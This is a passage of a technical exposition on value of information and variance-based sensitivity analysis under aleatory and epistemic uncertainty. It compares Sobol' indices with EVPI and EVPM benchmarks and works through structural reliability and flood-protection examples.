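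Averaging the output can also remove an epistemic input from the analysis altogether. Zhu and Sudret's example is the output $X_1+X_2Z$, where $Z$ is the noise and all three quantities are independent and standard normal. $X_2$ sets the size of the noise. Its Sobol' index depends on what the analyst analyses:

| What the analyst analyses | Index of $X_1$ | Index of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The output, with $Z$ as an input | 50% | 0% |
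| The mean of the output over $Z$ | 100% | 0% |
| The variance of the output over $Z$ | 0% | 100% |
| The output with $Z$ held at the value $z$ | $1/(1+z^2)$ | $z^2/(1+z^2)$ |

In the first row, the missing 50% is an interaction between $X_2$ and the noise. Zhu and Sudret conclude that asking which input has the strongest effect is too vague, and that the analyst has to choose the index to suit the purpose. When the purpose is a decision, the utility determines which index to use.

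To see how, let a project pay $0.5+X_1+X_2Z$, against 0 for staying out. Someone who cares only about the average payoff goes ahead whatever $X_2$ is, so learning $X_2$ is worth nothing to them, and the zeros in the first two rows are the right answer. A risk-averse person might have the utility $-e^{-Y/2}$, where $Y$ is the payoff. Staying out then has a utility of −1. Averaging the utility over $Z$ gives

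$$\bar u=-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{0.5+X_1}{2}+\frac{X_2^2}{8}\Big),$$

which still contains $X_2$. If this person knows $X_2$ but not $X_1$, the expected utility of going ahead is $-\exp\big((X_2^2-1)/8\big)$, which beats staying out exactly when $X_2$ lies between −1 and 1. Without that knowledge it is about −1.02, so they stay out. Learning $X_2$ therefore changes the decision with probability 68%. An analyst who averaged the payoff first would get −0.88 for going ahead. They would recommend a project that this person should decline, and would report that $X_2$ was irrelevant.

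Linearity is not a necessary condition for getting the information values right. Take the earlier decision to guess the output, with a penalty of $(Y-a)^2$. With $m=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}]$, the average penalty over the randomness is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}})+(m-a)^2.$$

Averaging the output first drops the variance term, so the expected penalty is too low. But that term doesn't contain $a$, so it affects neither the best guess nor the gain from learning an input.

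It is also possible to get the information values right and the decision wrong. Straub and colleagues consider a utility for designs in which too little capacity costs more than too much:

$$u=-c\,\big\{e^{\gamma(Y-a)}-\gamma(Y-a)-1\big\},$$

where $Y$ is the demand, $a$ is the capacity, and $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. If the demand is $m$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best capacity for a known $m$ is $m+\gamma\sigma^2/2$. An engineer who averages the demand first will choose $m$. For a dike with $\gamma=1$ per metre and noise of 1 metre, that is half a metre too low. The information value of $m$ still comes out right, because the noise calls for the same extra half-metre whatever $m$ is.

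### A random load and its unknown centre

Some analysts do not average and instead give the full model every uncertain quantity as an input. This causes trouble when one input is a parameter of another. Let a random load $S$ scatter around an unknown centre $M$, and let the output be some function of the load, $Y=f(S)$. The total effect of an input is the share of the variance that one would expect to remain if one knew all the *other* inputs. With $M$ and $S$ both in the list, the total effect of $M$ is

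$$T_M=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=0,$$

because $Y$ has no variance left once $S$ is known. Analysts often take a total effect of zero as permission to stop worrying about an input. But $M$ is the quantity that a longer record of loads would reveal.

The main effect of $M$ gives a different picture. Take the simplest output, the load itself, and let the scatter around $M$ have variance $\sigma^2$ whatever $M$ is. Then $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid M]$ moves one for one with $M$, and

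$$S_M=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)+\sigma^2}.$$

In an example by Straub and colleagues, $M$ has variance 1 and the load scatters around it with variance 1.645, so the main effect of $M$ is 38%. Its total effect is 0%. A total effect can't be smaller than the main effect when all inputs are independent, so this result is a sign that the inputs are dependent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) gives the general result for two inputs, where the output equals the first, which is normal, and the second is only correlated with the first. The second input has a main effect of $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, and a total effect of zero.

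Whether zero is the wrong answer depends on the purpose. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes an index meant to detect inputs the model doesn't need, even if they are correlated with inputs it does need. That is useful to someone who wants a simpler model, and $M$ is redundant in a model that receives $S$ directly. But someone deciding what to study needs an index that is nonzero for $M$.

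The remedy is to write the load as its centre plus noise, $S=M+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $M$, and to use $M$ and $\varepsilon$ as the inputs. Knowing everything except $M$ now means knowing only $\varepsilon$, so that

$$T_M=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(M+\varepsilon\mid \varepsilon)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)+\sigma^2}=38\%.$$

The total effect now agrees with the main effect, and the noise accounts for the other 62%.

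A parameter doesn't always shift a distribution without changing its shape. The general version draws a number $U$ evenly between 0 and 1 and sets

$$S=F^{-1}(U\mid M),$$

where $F(\cdot\mid M)$ is the cumulative distribution of the load for a given $M$. For a waiting time that is exponential with unknown mean $\mu$, for example, this gives $-\mu\ln(1-U)$. Zhong, Fu and Wei (2026), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses*, use this step to prepare a model for a sensitivity measure that requires independent inputs. After it, all the randomness is in $U$, all the lack of knowledge is in the parameters, and the output is an ordinary function of both.

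One limit of the rewriting is that a total effect can include interactions with the noise, which no study of $M$ would remove. If the output is the square of the load, and $M$ and $\varepsilon$ are both standard normal, $M$ has a main effect of 25% and a total effect of 75%. The difference, half the variance, comes from $M$ and the noise acting together, and it would remain even if $M$ were known.

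The second limit is that the same facts allow more than one rewriting. Let $M$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the load $S$ be standard normal in both cases, so that it is independent of $M$. The inverse-distribution formula then gives a load that doesn't involve $M$, so the total effect of $M$ is zero. But $S=M\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ standard normal and independent of $M$, gives the same joint distribution of $M$ and the load, and under this formula the total effect of $M$ is 100%, because $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't determine the sign of $S$.

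Averaging over the randomness avoids both problems. The reduced output $\mathbb{E}[f(S)\mid M]$ no longer contains $S$ or any noise and is the same for every rewriting. The information value of $M$ is also the same, because it depends only on the joint distribution of $M$ and the utility. Analysts who rank inputs by information value can therefore safely include both $S$ and $M$, provided they don't present the value of $S$ as a reason for research.

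### Unknowns that several components share

The order of averaging matters most when several random events depend on the same unknown. Suppose a machine has two identical components, and their common failure probability $p$ is either 0 or 0.2, at even odds. Once $p$ has a definite value, the components fail independently. Each fails with probability 0.1 on average, so it may seem that both fail with probability $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. The correct calculation squares $p$ first and averages afterwards:

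$$\mathbb{E}[p^2]=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0.04)=0.02.$$

In general, $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ exceeds $(\mathbb{E}[p])^2$ by the variance of $p$, which is 0.01 here. If the first component fails, $p$ must be 0.2, so the second component fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. With three such components, the chance that all fail is 0.004, four times the 0.001 that multiplying the average probabilities gives. If the machine needs every component, the error goes the other way, as it did with the overtopping of the river levee, and multiplication overstates the chance of a breakdown.

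The mistake is to average over the unknown $p$ separately for each component. A reduced model averages only over the randomness, for the machine as a whole, and keeps $p$ as an input, so its output here is $p^2$. Suppose a double failure costs 100 and a backup that prevents it costs 1.5. Without the backup, the expected loss is 2, so the backup is worth buying. Learning $p$ first would save the backup's cost half the time, so the information value of $p$ is 0.75. An analyst who gives each component a failure probability of 0.1 expects a loss of only 1, rejects the backup, and can't calculate the information value of $p$ because $p$ is no longer in the model.

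Mahsuli and Haukaas (2012), in *Sensitivity Measures for Minimizing Model Uncertainty in Probabilistic Analysis*, faced a related problem when estimating earthquake losses for 622 buildings on the University of British Columbia's Vancouver campus. Their calculation had more than 3,000 models but only about 300 random variables, which meant many buildings had to share the same unknown parameters. When they set all the epistemic inputs to their mean values, the calculation understated the probability of high losses. Shared unknowns are probably part of the reason, because an error in the model for one type of building affects every building of that type. To decide which models to improve, they then estimated how much a small change in each model's epistemic uncertainty would change the probability of a loss above $100 million. Concrete shear wall buildings and the models of how they respond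 to shaking ranked highest.

### Failure probabilities with two classes of input

Averaging first makes a large difference for rare failures. Li and colleagues use a component with a normally distributed resistance (mean 50, standard deviation 10) and a normally distributed load (mean 20, standard deviation 4), which fails with probability 0.27%. Suppose the engineers don't know the mean resistance and consider 45 and 55 equally likely. The failure probability is then either 1.01% or 0.06%, which averages to 0.54%, twice the figure for a mean of 50. The mean resistance changes the failure probability by a factor of about 17, yet it accounts for only 0.4% of the variance in *whether* the component fails, because the outcome of a rare event is almost entirely chance. After averaging over the random load and resistance, it accounts for all the remaining variance, because it is the only epistemic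 input.

Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, in *A framework for global reliability sensitivity analysis in the presence of multi-uncertainty*, build a sensitivity measure on that averaged quantity. They divide the inputs into type A, usually the aleatory ones, and type B, on which the engineers could collect data. For each set $\theta_B$ of type B values, they calculate the failure probability $P_F(\theta_B)$ by averaging over type A. Their measure is the Sobol' index of its logarithm to base 10:

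$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\log_{10} P_F(\Theta_B)\mid \Theta_{B,i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\log_{10} P_F(\Theta_B)\big)}.$$

Without the logarithm, each index would equal the corresponding index of the failure event itself, multiplied by a constant: the ratio of the event's variance to the variance of $P_F$. This constant is about 230 in the example above. As in Zhu and Sudret's result, averaging alone would therefore change the size of the indices but not their ranking, which the logarithm can change. Ehre and colleagues chose the logarithm to bring out the inputs that alter the order of magnitude of the failure probability, and because it gives a smooth function that is easier to approximate from few model runs.

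Their first example is a truss, a frame of connected rods, which carries six random loads and fails if it sags more than a set limit. In Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2018), *Efficient estimation of variance-based reliability sensitivities in the presence of multi-uncertainty*, only the stiffness and cross-section of the rods were type B, and those of the horizontal rods mattered most. The later paper added to type B the two unknown parameters of the distribution that all six loads come from. These became the most important inputs, although the loads themselves stayed in type A. An engineer who classed everything about the loads as irreducible would have spent the budget testing steel, when records of past loads would have been more useful.

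The second example is the wind-turbine foundation that Straub and colleagues later analysed by information value. Type A contained only the sideways load, and type B contained the load's two parameters and everything about the soil. Ehre and colleagues tried three stress limits, and at each one the most important input was the rate at which the soil gets stronger with depth. Its lead grew as the limit rose and failure became rarer. They advise a decision-maker who can collect data on only one input to choose this one.

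The information values support that advice only in part. The two load parameters accounted for nearly all of the summed information values with the cheap repair, and still had the larger share with the expensive one. A ranking that uses the logarithm gives equal weight to every tenfold change in the failure probability. An increase from one in a million to one in ten thousand therefore counts for twice as much as an increase from one in a hundred to one in ten, although the second adds about 900 times as much expected cost. The cheap repair costs a ten-thousandth as much as a failure, so if it removes the risk, it pays for itself whenever the failure probability exceeds one in ten thousand. The current estimate is nearly four times that, so the engineers should repair now, and information is valuable only if it can bring the probability below the threshold. Learning about the soil alone evidently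 seldom brings it below the threshold, or does so only by a small margin.

Ehre and colleagues' measure is therefore better for finding out why a failure probability is so uncertain than for deciding which study to fund. They suggest linking it to the expected value of partial perfect information as a next step.

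## The expected value of a perfect model, and the fraction it gives

An information value is an amount of utility, often money, so a decision-maker can compare it directly with the price of a study. It is harder to tell from the number alone whether the value is large for the decision. In the go-or-no-go example, learning $\theta_1$ is worth 0.059, which could be most of what research can achieve or a tiny part of it. To find out, the analyst divides the information value by a benchmark.

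### Two benchmarks

The usual benchmark is the EVPI. A decision-maker with perfect information learns every input, random ones included, and only then chooses:

$$\mathrm{EVPI}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a u(X,a)\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(X,a)].$$

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as a loss from uncertainty, because it is what one expects to lose by choosing before knowing the state of the world. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) calculate it this way in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, for an authority considering a policy to cut traffic pollution. The policy is worth adopting if it averts more than 500 strokes a year. The current estimate is 375, so the authority does not adopt it. If the true figure is 400, the authority loses nothing by that decision. If it is 600, the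 authority forgoes a net gain equivalent to averting 100 strokes a year. The EVPI is the average of these losses over all the figures the authority considers possible.

The EVPM is the gain from learning only the epistemic inputs:

$$\mathrm{EVPM}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(X,a)\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(X,a)].$$

A "perfect model" in this sense leaves no uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, but it still cannot predict the outcome because of the remaining randomness. If $\theta_1$ is 0.5 and $\theta_2$ is 0.3, a perfect model of the project gives a payoff with mean 0.8 and a standard deviation of 3. To calculate the EVPM, one averages each option over the randomness and then picks the best option, whereas for the EVPI one picks the best option in every possible future and then averages.

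In the levee example, a perfect model would reveal only whether the levee is weak, so the EVPM is the €2.4 million calculated earlier. For the EVPI, suppose the €20 million of expected damage behind a weak levee comes from a 50% chance of a great flood that would do €40 million of damage. With perfect information, the town would reinforce only if the levee is weak and the flood is coming. The probability of both is 10%, so the expected cost is €0.3 million. Deciding now costs €3 million, so the EVPI is €2.7 million. The levee's strength is the only epistemic input, so it accounts for all of the EVPM, and it accounts for 89% of the EVPI.

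### Why the benchmarks come in a fixed order

An epistemic input's information value can never exceed the EVPM, and the EVPM can never exceed the EVPI. To prove both at once, let $A$ be a set of inputs and $B$ a larger set that contains $A$. For any option $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X,a)\mid A]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[u(X,a)\mid B]\,\big|\,A\big]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[u(X,a')\mid B]\,\Big|\,A\Big].$$

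The first step is the law of total expectation, and the second holds because no option can do better than the best option given $B$. The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so the inequality also holds for whichever option is best given $A$. Averaging over $A$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(X,a)\mid A]\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(X,a)\mid B]\Big].$$

If we subtract the expected utility of the best decision now from both sides, the left side becomes the value of learning $A$ and the right side becomes the value of learning $B$. Setting $A=X_i$ and $B=X_{\mathrm{ep}}$ gives $V_i\le\mathrm{EVPM}$, and setting $A=X_{\mathrm{ep}}$ and $B=X$ gives $\mathrm{EVPM}\le\mathrm{EVPI}$.

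*Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) proves the same result from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function. It states the result as a strict inequality, which is slightly too strong, because the two values are equal if learning the additional inputs in $B$ could never change the decision.

The EVPM equals the EVPI if the model has no aleatory inputs, because $X_{\mathrm{ep}}$ is then the whole of $X$. A reduced model has only epistemic inputs, so its EVPI is the EVPM of the full model. The model in the pollution example is reduced, because the "true figure" of 600 strokes is an annual average and the model doesn't include chance variation from year to year. The quantity that Jackson and colleagues call the EVPI is therefore an EVPM in the terms used here, as it usually is in health economics.

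The two can also be equal when much randomness remains, if it affects all options in the same way. If declining the project paid $\varepsilon$ instead of 0, $\varepsilon$ would cancel in the comparison, and knowing it would be worth nothing to someone whose utility is the payoff.

### The benchmarks in the go-or-no-go example

The information value of $\theta_1$ came from a formula for normal payoffs. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the integral behind it to Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. With an expected payoff of 1, the value depends only on $s$, the standard deviation of whatever the research will reveal:

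$$V(s)=s\,\varphi(1/s)-\Phi(-1/s).$$

One formula thus covers every case, from a single input to perfect information:

| What the decision-maker learns | $s$ | Chance that the decision changes | Average gain when it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_2$ | $\sqrt{0.2}$ | 1.3% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| $\theta_1$ | $\sqrt{0.8}$ | 13% | 0.45 | 0.059 |
| $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ (EVPM) | 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
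| $\varepsilon$ | 3 | 37% | 2.06 | 0.763 |
| Everything (EVPI) | $\sqrt{10}$ | 38% | 2.19 | 0.824 |

Someone who decides now expects a payoff of 1. A perfect model would raise that to 1.083, and perfect information would raise it to 1.824. The perfect model adds so little because most of the risk comes from the noise. A project that goes ahead now has a 38% chance of losing money, and one chosen using a perfect model would still have a 34% chance.

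Learning $\theta_1$ is worth 71% of the EVPM but only 7% of the EVPI. For $\theta_2$ the figures are 2.4% and 0.2%. Judged against the EVPM, research on $\theta_1$ would achieve most of what any research could, although its value looks negligible against the EVPI.

The formula assumes a choice between two options whose difference in utility is normally distributed. Lee and colleagues extend it to three options, and believe that no general closed formula exists for more. They apply the extended formula to a trial in which 449 patients with chronic lung disease received one, two or three inhaled drugs. If a year of life in full health is worth 50,000 Canadian dollars, their formula gives an EVPI of $1,019. Resampling the trial data gives $976, with a standard error of $61. This EVPI is also an EVPM as defined here, because it is the value of learning each treatment's average result.

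### Choosing the divisor

Dividing every information value by the same number preserves the ranking of the inputs and the ratios between their values. The divisor affects how large the values look and what a reader can conclude from their size.

In their earlier paper on structural reliability, Straub and colleagues used two divisors, the sum of all the inputs' information values and the EVPI, and considered the EVPI the natural choice. In their 2025 paper, they keep the EVPI as an option but call the EVPM "fairer" because nobody can learn the inherent randomness. In their example with three protection systems, the EVPI is two and a half times the EVPM.

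If the variance of $\varepsilon$ in the go-or-no-go example is 99 instead of 9, learning $\theta_1$ is still worth 0.059, research can still achieve at most 0.083, and a research budget would still go to the same study. But the EVPI rises from 0.82 to 3.5, so the value of $\theta_1$ falls from 7% of the EVPI to less than 2%. A low fraction of the EVPI can therefore mean either that the input matters little or that the outcome is noisy, whereas a low fraction of the EVPM can't be due to noise that research can't reduce.

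The EVPI still has uses. It does not depend on which uncertainties the analyst classes as reducible, so analysts who disagree about that will still agree on the EVPI. It also works as a quick screen, because it is an upper limit on the value of any study. If it is smaller than the price of the cheapest study, no research is worthwhile. And it is the better benchmark when part of the randomness may become predictable, as when a town can wait for a flood forecast.

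Dividing by the sum of the information values makes the shares add up to 100%. Straub and colleagues recommend this for comparisons with other sensitivity indices that also sum to one, and it requires no further calculation. However, the shares do not measure how much is at stake. Straub and colleagues find that as a repair decision becomes more clear-cut, the most important input's share approaches 100% even though its information value shrinks towards zero. Adding another input also changes the shares.

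The wind-turbine foundation shows how much the divisors can differ. The EVPI depends only on the failure probability, 3.66 in 10,000, the cost of failure, 100 million, and the cost of repair. If the repair costs 10,000, the engineers should repair now. With perfect information they would save that cost unless the foundation was going to fail, so the EVPI is $10{,}000\times(1-0.000366)$, or about 9,996. If the repair costs 100,000, they should leave the foundation alone. With perfect information they would repair it only if it was going to fail, saving 100 million less the repair cost, so the EVPI is about 36,600.

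| Input | Value, cheap repair | Share of sum | Share of EVPI | Value, expensive repair | Share of sum | Share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load parameter $a_H$ | 678 | 36% | 7% | 8,019 | 36% | 22% |
| Load parameter $b_H$ | 1,176 | 63% | 12% | 6,071 | 28% | 17% |
| Soil strength, increase with depth | 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 7,414 | 34% | 20% |
| Soil strength at ground level | 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 542 | 2% | 1% |

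The information values for the cheap repair are rough. Over 100 repeated simulations, the estimates for $a_H$ and $b_H$ had standard deviations of 63% and 31% of their means. Even so, the value of $a_H$ is about the same share of the sum for both repairs, while for the expensive repair its share of the EVPI is three times as large and its value in money is twelve times as large.

The paper does not report the EVPM of the foundation, but the ordering gives limits for it. With the cheap repair, the EVPM is at least 1,176, the largest information value in the table, and at most 9,996. Learning $b_H$ is therefore worth between 12% and 100% of the EVPM. That range is too wide to be useful, so an analyst who wants the fraction has to calculate the EVPM.

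The label "EVPI" in a published paper may not show whether the divisor is the EVPI or the EVPM. *Uptake Rates of Risk-Reducing Surgeries for Women at Increased Risk* analyses the cost-effectiveness of testing women for inherited cancer risk and reports an EVPI of €1,680 per person. Learning how many women choose preventive surgery is worth €239, or 14% of that. The next most valuable groups are the incidence of cancer among mutation carriers (€207), the protective effect of surgery (€188) and the quality-of-life weights (€154). Each estimate has a standard error of about €25, so the order of neighbouring groups is uncertain. The €1,680 is the value of learning all the *parameters* of the model. If the model averages over individual women, as is normal in the field, the 14% is a fraction of the EVPM and is not comparable with the 7% for $\theta_1$ or with the shares of the EVPI in the foundation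 example.

### Compared with shares of variance

With the noise averaged out, the Sobol' indices are 80% for $\theta_1$ and 20% for $\theta_2$. The information values of the two parameters are 71% and 2.4% of the EVPM. Both measures use the same reduced model and describe the same research, but $\theta_2$ looks much less important by its information value than by its Sobol' index.

The reason is in the slope of $V(s)$. Differentiating the formula gives $V'(s)=\varphi(1/s)$, which is close to zero when $s$ is small. Research that can move the expected payoff by only a little almost never moves it below zero, so it has almost no value, although it removes a fifth of the reducible variance. The gap therefore depends on how far the project is from the point where the decision would change. The calculation for other expected payoffs, with the same variances, shows how much:

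| Expected payoff of going ahead | EVPM | $\theta_1$, share of EVPM | $\theta_2$, share of EVPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 46% | less than 0.01% |

The Sobol' indices are 80% and 20% in every row, since the variances are the same. The fractions add up to more than 100% in the top row, where the two options are equally good, and to less than 100% in the other rows.

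The slope is always positive, so in a choice of this kind, ranking inputs by information value gives the same order as ranking them by the variance they explain. A table by Borgonovo and colleagues, for 21 correlated normal inputs and the same choice between a payoff and zero, seems to contradict this. Inputs 8 to 14 each explain 6.4% of the variance and have an information value of 0.002, while inputs 15 to 21 each explain 9.2% and have a value of only 0.001. The 0.001 appears to be a misprint. The formula gives the other two values in the table, 0.265 and 0.002, exactly if each input has a mean of 1, rather than the 0 stated in the paper. With those means, the value for inputs 15 to 21 is 0.010, which agrees with the ranking by variance.

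### When the decision is a guess

If the decision is to choose a guess $a$ for the output $Y$, with a penalty of $(Y-a)^2$, the fraction equals the Sobol' index. The first section gave this result for the whole output. Deriving it for one particular value $x_i$ shows where the value of information comes from and extends the result to the EVPM.

Let $\mu$ be the mean of $Y$, which is the best guess now, and $m(x_i)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i=x_i]$ the best guess after learning $x_i$. Someone who learns $x_i$ but sticks with $\mu$ has an expected penalty of

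$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2\mid X_i=x_i]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_i=x_i)+\big(m(x_i)-\mu\big)^2.$$

Someone who switches to $m(x_i)$ has only the first term. The gain is the difference, $(m(x_i)-\mu)^2$, which is the squared shift in the best guess. Averaging it over $X_i$ gives

$$V_i=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_i)\big].$$

The earlier paper by Straub and colleagues subtracts the expected penalty after learning $X_i$ from the expected penalty now. The 2025 paper by Straub and colleagues reaches the same conclusion, but its remark on the subject wrongly gives the gain from learning $x_i$ as the conditional variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_i=x_i)$, which is the penalty that remains. An analyst who followed that step literally would find that learning $\theta_1$ removes 92% of the uncertainty about the project's payoff, when the right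 figure is 8%.

The drop in variance, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_i=x_i)$, has the same average as the gain from learning $X_i$, but the two can differ for a particular $x_i$. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that the variance measure can be negative for individual values, which a value of information never is. For example, let $Y=X_2Z$, where $X_2$ and $Z$ are independent and standard normal. The variance of $Y$ is 1, and it rises to 4 on learning that $X_2=2$, so the drop is −3. The best guess of $Y$ is 0 both before and after, so the gain is 0.

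The EVPI is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, because perfect information leaves no penalty. With a perfect model, the penalty that remains is the average variance due to randomness, and hence

$$\mathrm{EVPM}=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}})\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}]\big).$$

This is the variance of the reduced model's output. So while the fraction of the EVPI is the Sobol' index of $X_i$ in the full model, the fraction of the EVPM is its Sobol' index in the reduced model:

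$$\frac{V_i}{\mathrm{EVPM}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}])}.$$

When the task is to estimate the payoff of going ahead, the EVPI is 10 and the EVPM is 1. Learning $\theta_1$ is worth 0.8, which is 8% of the EVPI and 80% of the EVPM. These percentages are the Sobol' indices of $\theta_1$ in the comparison before and after averaging, so an analyst who chooses between the two indices is also choosing a benchmark. The EVPM is 10% of the EVPI, and this share is the Sobol' index of all the epistemic inputs taken as a group.

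With other penalties, the fractions of the EVPM no longer exactly equal the Sobol' indices, though the difference can be small. Jackson and colleagues note that if the penalty is the absolute error instead of its square, the best guess is the median and the expected penalty is the mean absolute deviation. For a normal payoff this deviation is proportional to the standard deviation, so the value of learning $\theta_1$ is proportional to $\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{9.2}$ and the EVPM is proportional to $\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{9}$. The fractions of the EVPM are 79.6% for $\theta_1$ and 19.6% for $\theta_2$, almost the same as the Sobol' indices. So in this example the Sobol' indices misstate the value of $\theta_2$ mainly because the real decision is a choice between two options. Small corrections to the forecast rarely change that choice, but they can all improve a guess.

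## A worked choice between three protection systems

Guessing a value under a squared penalty is an unusual decision, and the go-or-no-go example leaves out costs, capacities and damage. Straub and colleagues use a fuller example throughout their 2025 paper, in which a decision-maker buys one of three systems that protect against a hazard such as a flood. They then let the decision-maker choose any capacity, which noticeably changes the value of information about the same inputs.

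### The systems and their inputs

System 1 costs €13 million, System 2 costs €15 million and System 3 costs €17 million. The dearer systems can withstand more. If $S$ is the highest load during the period, $R_a$ is the resistance of system $a$ and $C_F$ is the damage per unit of excess load, the total damage is

$$Y(a)=C_F\cdot\max(S-R_a,\,0).$$

Load is measured here in metres of water, though the choice of unit is arbitrary. If $C_F$ is €30 million per metre, a flood of 10.5 metres against a resistance of 10 metres does €15 million of damage. The utility is the negative of the sum of the damage and the price of the system.

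| Input | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load $S$ | Gumbel, centred on $M$ | $M+0.58$ | 1.28 | Aleatory |
| Centre of the load, $M$ | Normal | 7.5 | 1 | Epistemic |
| Resistance $R_1$ | Lognormal | 10 | 1 | Epistemic |
| Resistance $R_2$ | Lognormal | 12 | 1 | Epistemic |
| Resistance $R_3$ | Lognormal | 14 | 1 | Epistemic |
| Failure cost $C_F$ | Lognormal | €30 million | €10 million | Epistemic |

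Only the load itself is aleatory. Its centre $M$, the most likely value of the highest load, is a fixed number that load records could reveal. Treating the resistances as epistemic assumes that tests could reveal them before anyone buys a system.

Because the utility is linear in the damage, the analyst can average the damage over $S$ first. When the resistance is well above $M$, this average is close to

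$$C_F\,e^{-(R_a-M)}.$$

One more metre of resistance therefore cuts the expected damage by a factor of about 2.7, and raising the centre by one metre increases it by the same factor.

### The best decision now

The table has two damage columns, both in millions of euros. The first gives the damage if every epistemic input equals its mean. The second gives the expected damage, which Straub and colleagues calculate by averaging over all the uncertainty.

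| System | Price | Damage with inputs at their means | Total | Expected damage | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2.41 | 15.41 | 5.31 | 18.31 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | 15.33 | 0.84 | **15.84** |
| 3 | 17 | 0.05 | 17.05 | 0.12 | 17.12 |

The best decision now is System 2, which is €1.28 million better than System 3 and €2.47 million better than System 1. With the inputs at their means, Systems 1 and 2 are almost tied, so the main reason to reject System 1 is that it might be too weak. Because the damage formula contains an exponential, an $R_1$ of 9 instead of 10 raises the expected damage by more than €5 million, while an $R_1$ of 11 lowers it by only a little over €2 million. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore more than doubles the expected damage of System 1.

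### The information values and both fractions

The EVPM, the gain from learning all five epistemic inputs while the load remains random, is €0.92 million. The EVPI, the gain from also knowing the load, is €2.3 million. A perfect model would therefore lower the expected total from €15.84 million to about €14.9 million, and perfect information would lower it to about €13.5 million.

| Input | Information value (€) | Share of EVPM | Share of EVPI | Chance that the decision changes | Average gain when it does (€) |
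|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 459,000 | 49.8% | 20% | 36% | 1.3 million |
| $M$ | 336,000 | 36.5% | 15% | 37% | 0.9 million |
| $R_2$ | 81,000 | 8.8% | 3.5% | 7% | 1.2 million |
| $C_F$ | 2,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2 million |
| $R_3$ | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| $S$ (aleatory) | 1,880,000 | – | 82% | – | – |

The average gains are the information values divided by the chances of a change, so they are approximate, especially for $C_F$.

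Knowing the random load $S$ would be worth far more than knowing any other input. A decision-maker who knew $S$ but not the resistances could buy System 1 whenever the load was going to stay below about 9, which happens nearly three times in four. But nobody can know $S$ in advance, even with a perfect model. Dividing its value by the EVPM would give 204%, which makes no sense as a share. The proof that an information value cannot exceed the EVPM covers only inputs that a perfect model would reveal. Analysts should leave aleatory inputs out of the division whatever the result, because one with a small effect might give a believable 20%, and the mistake would be harder to notice than a fraction above 100%.

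The fractions of the EVPM add up to about 95%. The other 5% comes from learning several inputs together. For example, the zero for $R_3$ in the table means that studying $R_3$ *alone* would be a waste of money. But if tests had already shown that $R_2$ was about 10.6, Systems 2 and 3 would be almost equally good, and learning $R_3$ could then settle the choice.

### Why the rejected system's resistance is worth most

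Half of what research could achieve comes from testing a system the decision-maker doesn't intend to buy. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), which concerns computer programs that learn by trial which actions give the highest reward, helps explain why. Learning the exact value of an action helps only if an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best, or if the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The gain is the difference between the learned value and the expected value of the action that previously looked best in the first case, or of the runner-up in the second.

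The same reasoning works for the three resistances, because learning the resistance of one system reveals nothing about the other two. Let $L_a(r)$ be the expected damage with system $a$ if its resistance is $r$ and everything else remains uncertain. In millions of euros, the information values are

$$V_{R_1}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;15.84-13-L_1(R_1)\big)\big],$$

$$V_{R_2}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;15+L_2(R_2)-17.12\big)\big],$$

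$$V_{R_3}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;15.84-17-L_3(R_3)\big)\big].$$

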